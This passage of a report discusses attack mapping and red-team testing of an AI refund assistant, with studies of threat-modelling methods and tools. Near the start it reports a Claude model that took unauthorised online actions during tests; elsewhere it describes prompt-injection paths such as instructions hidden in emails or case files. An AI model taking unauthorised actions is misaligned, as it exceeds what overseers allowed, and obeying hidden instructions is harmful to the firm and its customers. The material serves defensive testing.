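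The brief still needs limits even with isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access for its own tests, and the model took unauthorised actions online. In both cases the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. The refund assistant is far less capable of breaking into anything, but the testers may bring more capable AI attack tools, and the map should show those too.

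### Room for open exploration

A map can include only the attacks its makers thought of, and the P1 brief narrows the search further by limiting testers to one claim for eight days. A popular solution is to tell testers to find whatever they can.

That solution has had mixed results. Feffer and colleagues found that developers chose broad goals in the hope of more varied attacks but didn't always get them. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the same risk area because it was easy to produce harmful output there, and harder areas could go untested. Subject-matter experts with more time explored different risks in more detail. The exercises differed in instructions, time and expertise, so it is hard to separate the effects of each. Still, the pattern suggests that in a short test with no list, testers will drift towards whatever is easiest to break.

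It therefore seems best to do both, separately. Suppose the retailer buys 11 tester-days. P1 takes eight, P4 takes half a day, and half a day goes to checking the restriction on the assistant's account that closed P3. The remaining two days are for testing without a target. One tester who hasn't read the register spends them at the start with the test inbox and the public help pages, and writes a line about every idea tried, including the failures. The tester reads the register only after this, then joins the work on P1. Two days is a judgement, and a newer or less familiar system would justify more.

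If the explorer finds a serious weakness that nobody had listed, the group should ask why. Perhaps nobody in the session knew that part of the system, or somebody mentioned the idea and the note-taker didn't write it down. Each reason calls for a different change to the next session.

### Starting from an attack

Some vendors sell this sequence in reverse, with the red-team test first. IBM's *Cyber training at the new speed of attack* describes a service in which simulated attackers gather information about a company and try to break in. Their findings then become the basis of a crisis exercise for technical staff and executives. IBM argues that generic scenarios lead companies to prepare for future risks while overlooking weaknesses they already have.

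The argument is strong for incident rehearsals, which IBM is selling, because people probably take a scenario more seriously when simulated attackers really did get in last month. The argument is weaker as a reason to skip attack mapping, since those attackers also have to decide where to start and which harms matter. If nobody tells them that the refund assistant exists, they may spend their time on the office network. The page doesn't compare this approach with others.

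The retailer can use the two in turn. It maps the attacks, tests P1, and if the attack works, builds its next rehearsal around the emails that succeeded. The staff then practise with a fraud that could have happened to them. They take any questions they can't answer, such as who reads the alerts at weekends, back to the working group.

### Threat-led testing in European finance

Large banks in the EU already have to settle the scope before testers start. In 2018 the European Central Bank and the national central banks published TIBER-EU, a framework for testing financial firms with attacks modelled on real adversaries. Countries could choose whether to adopt it. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for firms that the authorities select, generally at least once every three years. The ECB updated TIBER-EU in 2025 to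 match it.

Under DORA, a firm first identifies its critical or important functions, such as making payments, and the systems that support them, including those run by suppliers. The authority must validate this scope. An outside provider then studies who is likely to attack those functions and how, and the firm chooses at least three scenarios, most of them based on that research. One may involve a kind of attack that nobody has yet carried out. The testers then attack live systems for at least 12 weeks. Afterwards they review the attack with the defenders, and the firm draws up a plan for repairs.

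Much of this resembles the refund assistant's programme on a larger scale. It starts with losses, then covers attackers, a short list of scenarios and finally a plan for the fixes. But the rules don't require a tabletop exercise for the scoping, which a small control team does in secret so that the test also shows whether the defenders notice an attack.

A retailer that maps attacks in a room full of colleagues will find it hard to keep the later tests secret. If it wants to know whether reviewers would approve a false claim unread, as in P6, they can't know the date or details in advance. The person who schedules the test could tell only the sponsor and the head of security, and wait a few weeks after the session. Testing on live systems also gives more realistic results, because a simulated queue with simulated reviewers can't show what real ones do in December. A retailer could send a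 handful of false claims through the live queue and arrange with the payment company to block the payouts, but P1's thousands of emails belong in the test copy.

DORA doesn't apply to a shop, though it may apply to the shop's payment company. It is still a good precedent for settling the scope before testing, because regulators thought the scope important enough to check themselves. But it doesn't show how many more weaknesses a firm finds by working in that order.

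### Retesting and reopening the map

A finding stays open until testers have tried the attack again. How much retesting P1 needs depends on the repair. If developers change the refund function so that it pays only the original card, a tester can send a few dozen false requests straight to the function, including unusual ones such as an expired card, and be fairly confident in the repair. If developers only reword the system prompt, the result still depends on the model, and testers have to repeat the whole run with new wordings because the prompt may block only the old ones. In both cases, testers also resend the 50 honest emails to check that the repair doesn't cause a different loss by refusing honest customers.

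Successful attacks should also become permanent tests. According to NeuralTrust, the draft manual paired every confirmed attack with a way to detect it and added the attack to the automatic checks that run when developers release new software. The guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) also covers red teaming before and after release.

If testers don't get P1 to work, the entry stays in the register with a lower probability. On the group's earlier estimates, the chance that the attack works falls from 20% to 0.06 ÷ 0.86, or about 7%. That is low enough to leave the path open at the invented costs, but someone should review that decision when the costs change.

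The testers' other discoveries go onto the map the day they are reported. These include connections missing from the diagram, permissions wider than those listed in the table, and answers to cells marked "unknown". The working group then needs a rule for when to rerun the tests and when to bring everyone back.

| Change (invented) | Rerun the tests | Hold a new session |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Yes | Only if the results get worse |
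| The refund limit rises to 1,000 euros | Yes | Yes, because the attacker's reward has changed |
| Developers add a tool or a data source | Yes | Yes, if it can move money or show personal data |
| The retailer starts training on past emails | Yes | Yes, before the training starts |
| A tester or a fraudster uses a path that nobody listed | After the repair | Yes, a short one about what else the group missed |
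| A year passes without any of these | Yes | Yes, with at least two new participants |

The facilitator shouldn't hand out the old register at the start of a new session, because people will edit it instead of thinking. Participants should first write their cards in silence, as before, and compare them with the old register after the break. The facilitator should ask about any attack that is in the old register but on nobody's new card, since the retailer may have fixed the weakness or just stopped worrying about it.

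## How well paper exercises find real weaknesses

After a year of tests and repairs, the retailer in the invented refund-assistant example can judge its attack-path register by two standard measures. Recall is the share of real weaknesses that the register listed, and precision is the share of its entries that turned out to be real. The retailer would also want to know what each useful finding cost.

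Suppose that tests, fraud and complaints reveal eight real weaknesses during the year. Five were among the register's six paths, and the sixth path proved impossible. Recall is then 5 out of 8, or 63%, and precision 5 out of 6, or 83%. The half-day session took 40 hours of staff time, or eight hours per real weakness found. But if the security engineer's sealed list already contained three of the five, the group added only two, at 20 hours each.

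Even these figures would probably make the session look more effective than it was. Testers mostly follow the register, so they are more likely to confirm a listed weakness than to find an unlisted one. The total of eight also includes only the weaknesses found so far. Researchers face the same problem, because nobody has a complete list of a real system's weaknesses. They compare an exercise with a substitute, such as an expert's list or a set of deliberately planted flaws, and the results depend heavily on which one they choose.

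### STRIDE and a newspaper publisher

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how well people do with STRIDE. The system they analysed was a platform on which newspapers write, publish and sell digital editions, and it contained no AI. The participants were 57 final-year master's students in computer science, working in teams over three successive years. They had 7.5 hours of lectures, a four-hour lab session, about ten days to finish, and Microsoft's catalogue of typical threats to work through.

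Two of the researchers decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system and then marked the teams' reports. In the third year, the students had already added login and access controls to the system, and only one researcher marked the reports.

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 students in ten teams | 16 students in four teams |
| Average number of elements in the diagram | 14 | 47 |
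| Average hours of work per team | 25 | 74 |
| Precision | 81% | 76% |
| Recall | 36% | 31% |
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The hourly rate of 1.8 leaves out the time spent writing the threats up. With that included, it falls to 0.9.

Most of the threats the teams listed were right, but they missed about two thirds of those they could have listed. Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer didn't find more. The students rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty and don't seem to have realised how much they missed. Teams that had more difficulty searching for threats tended to find more of them. A group's satisfaction with its own register is therefore poor evidence that it is complete.

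The 36% doesn't measure how many real flaws the students found, because nobody attacked the system. A threat counted as correct if the researchers found it plausible and could match it to an entry in the catalogue, so a team could have lost marks for an original idea. In the refund assistant example, the customer who lies about ten damaged parcels might have been marked as an error. The study also can't show how well professionals would do, or how well people would do with a system that reads instructions hidden in emails.

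Part of the third year comes close to comparing structured with unstructured thinking. Before using STRIDE, the teams wrote security requirements for login and access. All of them neglected how the system would verify users' identities, although the researchers had explicitly asked about it. After the STRIDE analysis, the same teams required hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring for suspicious login attempts. They had also spent more time with the system by then, which could explain some of the improvement.

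The number of findings can also be misleading. In Tuma's industrial case study, participants who assessed risk last finished early and listed more medium- and low-priority threats. Those who assessed risk first wrote more detailed attack scenarios and discussed whether each attack was feasible. Testers would probably find the second group's lists more useful, even though they include fewer minor threats.

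### New York City Cyber Command

Very few studies track the results of a paper exercise in a working organisation. *The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2018) does so at the agency that defends New York City's government from cyberattacks. The agency's systems were again conventional, with no AI model.

In 2017, 25 of the agency's staff, more than a third of its workforce, took a one-hour class in a method borrowed from military planning. The analyst names the one asset on which an objective depends, lists what that asset needs, and asks what would stop each of those things working and who or what could cause that. After the class, each participant spent up to an hour applying the method to their own job with an interviewer present, and took 37 minutes on average to produce a defence plan.

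Together they proposed 147 measures. They judged that a third were new, nearly a third improved on existing agency practices, and the rest were already in place. Two of the agency's leaders reviewed the plans and thought 24 of the 25 would address the threats identified in them, though only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. The researchers had included a made-up entry as a check, and the leaders rejected it.

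Stevens and colleagues then looked at the agency's records from the next 120 days. The agency had acted on several of the proposals:

- It required a second login step for 80 accounts, which stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges.
- It put 1,331 monitoring sensors on computers that it hadn't been watching, and they picked up 541 intrusion attempts.
- It ran a 24-hour bug bounty, in which 17 outside researchers looked for flaws in one web service. They found three in a public server that the agency hadn't known about.

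These outcomes come from live systems, which makes them much better evidence than a questionnaire, and they show that the new defences did something useful. Nobody knows which weaknesses the staff failed to think of, so we can't tell how complete the analysis was. There was also no comparison group, because the researchers were working inside an operating agency. An agency that had just asked its staff what they would fix might have made the same changes.

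Many of the measures were standard advice. Stevens and colleagues count this in the method's favour, because the agency hadn't adopted these measures even though it complied with the applicable standards. This suggests that a paper exercise may help by getting an organisation to act on what some of its staff already know.

The bug bounty is the part most like a red-team test that follows a mapping session. Two participants had warned that automated scanners might miss complex flaws, and on one participant's recommendation the agency invited people to attack the service by hand. But the bounty would presumably have found the same three flaws if a manager had ordered it without threat modelling, so the result is better evidence for hands-on testing than for the discussion before it.

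After 30 days, 24 of the study's 25 participants found the method useful for their jobs, but only 13 could pick out a "critical capability", one of its basic terms. Because everyone worked separately, the study did not test whether ten people in a room find more weaknesses than ten people working alone.

### Rebuilding an expert threat model

The studies on AI systems are smaller. Von der Assen and colleagues tested their tool, ThreatFinderAI, on a platform that collects clinical data and trains models on it. Four experts (two in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science) first wrote a threat model of the platform by hand, which contained 44 threats.

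Seven people without cybersecurity knowledge then tried to produce the same threat model with the tool. Two were data scientists, three had degrees in software or information systems, one was a pharmacist and one a lawyer. They watched a tutorial and drew the platform with the tool's ready-made symbols. The tool suggested threats for each part of the drawing, and the participants chose the ones they thought relevant. According to the four experts, four of the seven, including the pharmacist, found every relevant threat.

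This result is less impressive than it sounds because the tool's catalogue of 96 threats includes all 44 on the experts' list. Someone who accepted the whole catalogue would have had perfect recall and a precision of 46%. The participants saw only the suggestions that matched their drawings, and the published results don't include how many irrelevant ones they kept. The experiment mainly tested whether people can recognise a threat on a list, which is easier than thinking of it. The experts had also compiled their list from industry reports and academic papers, much like the sources of the catalogue, so some agreement was to be expected. Nobody attacked the platform to see which of the 44 threats were real.

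A second trial, at a law firm, shows how a tool's filters can hide an attack path. The firm wanted a language model to draft objection letters from customer records and from case files supplied by an outside service. The users chose the confidentiality of customer data as their main goal, so they concentrated on leaks through the model's input and output. They set the case files aside because these weren't directly critical to the firm. That was reasonable for a study of business risk, but it is a mistake in attack mapping because an attacker could hide instructions in those files. A group that followed the data across each trust boundary would have examined them.

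### Measuring against flaws that are known to exist

Threat models can be checked more reliably against deliberately vulnerable software than against an expert's opinion. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) uses two such systems. One is a banking application with an AI customer support feature and 63 known flaws, and the other is a cloud system with seven. The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions of both to their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 model, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which is based on STRIDE. An expert then checked how many of the known flaws matched a threat that each tool had listed.

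ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws and Microsoft's tool covered 39. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in the AI customer support feature, while the best ThreMoLIA runs caught all ten. Most of the gap came from the other 60 flaws, of which ThreMoLIA covered 55 and Microsoft's tool covered 39.

The comparison does not measure precision. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, and that the number of valid threats is unlimited. This makes sense for a system designer, who may want to guard against a weakness before it exists. But a retailer with 11 tester-days needs to know how many of the suggested paths lead to no real flaw, since a long enough list would cover every flaw. The expert also accepted threats that described only the condition that made a flaw possible, so one broad entry might cover several flaws without telling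 a tester what to try.

GPT-5 may have learned about both applications during training, since their code is public. The researchers renamed them before showing them to the model, but this wouldn't disguise a distinctive design. The best result also came from combining two runs. On the banking application, the runs covered 54 and 52 flaws separately and 58 together. Two passes by different people might likewise find more than one pass, which would be another reason for the refund assistant's engineer to write a list before the group meets.

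Nobody has yet published a test of ThreMoLIA in the setting its developers intended. In 2025, Jedrzejewski and colleagues planned to compare it with the methods that security staff at an industrial partner already use. The 2026 experiment involved no working session, so it is evidence about a tool, not about how a group performs.

### Language models as helpers

A language model can also help people decide which threats on a list are real. Mbaka and Tuma (2024) tried this in a pilot for *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, with 41 master's students. Each student judged 20 threats to two common software tasks, updating a shared code repository and deploying a program in the cloud. Half the threats were realistic, and the researchers had made up the rest. Some students had GPT-3.5 Turbo (the model behind ChatGPT at the time), some had a data-flow diagram, some had both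 and some had neither.

| Help given | Real threats recognised, out of 10 | False threats accepted, out of 10 | Correct judgements, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The last column follows from the other two. Students who used the language model without a diagram recognised more real threats but also accepted more false ones, so overall they did about as well as students with no help. The model seems to have made them more willing to call a threat real, but no better at telling real threats from false ones. Students with both the model and a diagram did little better than guessing, which would get 10 right on average.

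With about ten students in each group, some of these differences are probably chance. The model is several generations old, and a current one would make fewer mistakes. The way students use a model may have changed less. Everyone who consulted the model took its first answer, and only two of those students had any hands-on security experience. Mbaka and Tuma planned a larger study with professionals, but its results don't seem to have appeared. A working group that wants a model's opinion on its register can write down its own judgements before asking.

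Models may also be weak at following an attack from one step to the next, which mapping an attack path requires. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested several models on sorting threats to 5G phone networks into the STRIDE categories. The models sometimes named only part of the damage when one attack could lead to another, as when an attacker who intercepts a message may also be able to change it. These models, too, are more than a year old.

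In *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain*, Hays and White (2024) propose that a language model run the exercise itself. They show ChatGPT facilitating an incident rehearsal and then criticising the players' answers. They also suggest "micro-tabletops" that a single engineer could hold every week. These would cost less than hiring an outside firm, which they estimate at 30,000 to 50,000 dollars per tabletop. If the firm's exercise turned up five real weaknesses, each would have cost at least 6,000 dollars to find.

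Their paper contains sample conversations but no trial, so it can't show whether the cheaper exercise is as good. Hays and White propose a team preparedness score that combines ratings of skills, knowledge, resources, cohesion, adaptability and experience. A team could improve this score without handling any exercise or incident better, because none of the six ratings depends directly on what happened in one. For an attack-mapping exercise, the better measure is whether testers later confirm what the team wrote down.

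### A trial of mapping before testing

None of these studies gave some red teams a map and left others without one. They therefore can't show how much a mapping exercise adds to the test that follows it. A university or a government institute could find out with a fairly modest trial:

1. Engineers build two AI assistants of similar size for invented companies. They plant a dozen flaws in each, spread across the model, the ordinary software, the business rules and the human approvals.
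2. Seven separate groups of five people hold a half-day mapping session on each assistant. They know nothing about the planted flaws. The 14 sessions produce 14 registers.
3. Fourteen pairs of testers attack both assistants. Each pair gets a register for one assistant and only the system documents for the other, and the organisers draw lots to decide which assistant comes with a register and which comes first.
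4. A judge who doesn't know which pairs had a register repeats every reported attack. The judge counts the flaws that are real, whether or not anyone planted them, and estimates the loss each could cause.

Each session takes 20 hours of staff time, or two and a half days. Testers working without a register should therefore get more time, perhaps six and a half tester-days instead of the four they get with one. Otherwise the trial would ignore the session's staff time, and a register would look useful even if the same hours of extra testing would have found more. The sessions and tests would take about 180 person-days, plus the work of building the assistants and judging the results.

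The trial can be small because every pair tests both assistants. In the first two years of the study by Scandariato and colleagues, the standard deviation between teams was about two thirds of the average number of correct threats. If testers vary as much, a trial that gave registers to one set of teams and not to another would need more than 100 teams in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% improvement. Comparing each pair's results on the two assistants removes most of the effect of differences in skill. Fourteen pairs would be enough if the remaining variation were about 30% of the average, a guess that a small pilot could check.

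Several groups need to map each assistant. If only one did, its register might be unusually good or bad, and the trial would measure the value of that register rather than of mapping in general.

The trial's weak point is its invented company, which might make it underrate a session at a real one. The main reason to map in a group is the knowledge of staff who have worked with the product for years, and people who learned their roles from a briefing that morning would know much less. Another set of testers could get a list that one security engineer had written in 20 hours, to show whether the group was worth having at all.

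A company can collect weaker evidence from its own tests with little extra work. In the refund assistant's programme, one tester explores the system before reading the register. If that tester finds three real weaknesses and two of them are already on the register, the estimated recall is two out of three. This is probably too high, since the tester and the group will both notice the easy weaknesses. With only three findings, recall could be almost anything, but 30 findings from ten exercises would narrow the margin of error to about 17 percentage points either way. The drone wargame at Carnegie Mellon included a similar check on paper, in which the attacking team proposed 11 attacks that the defenders hadn't anticipated.
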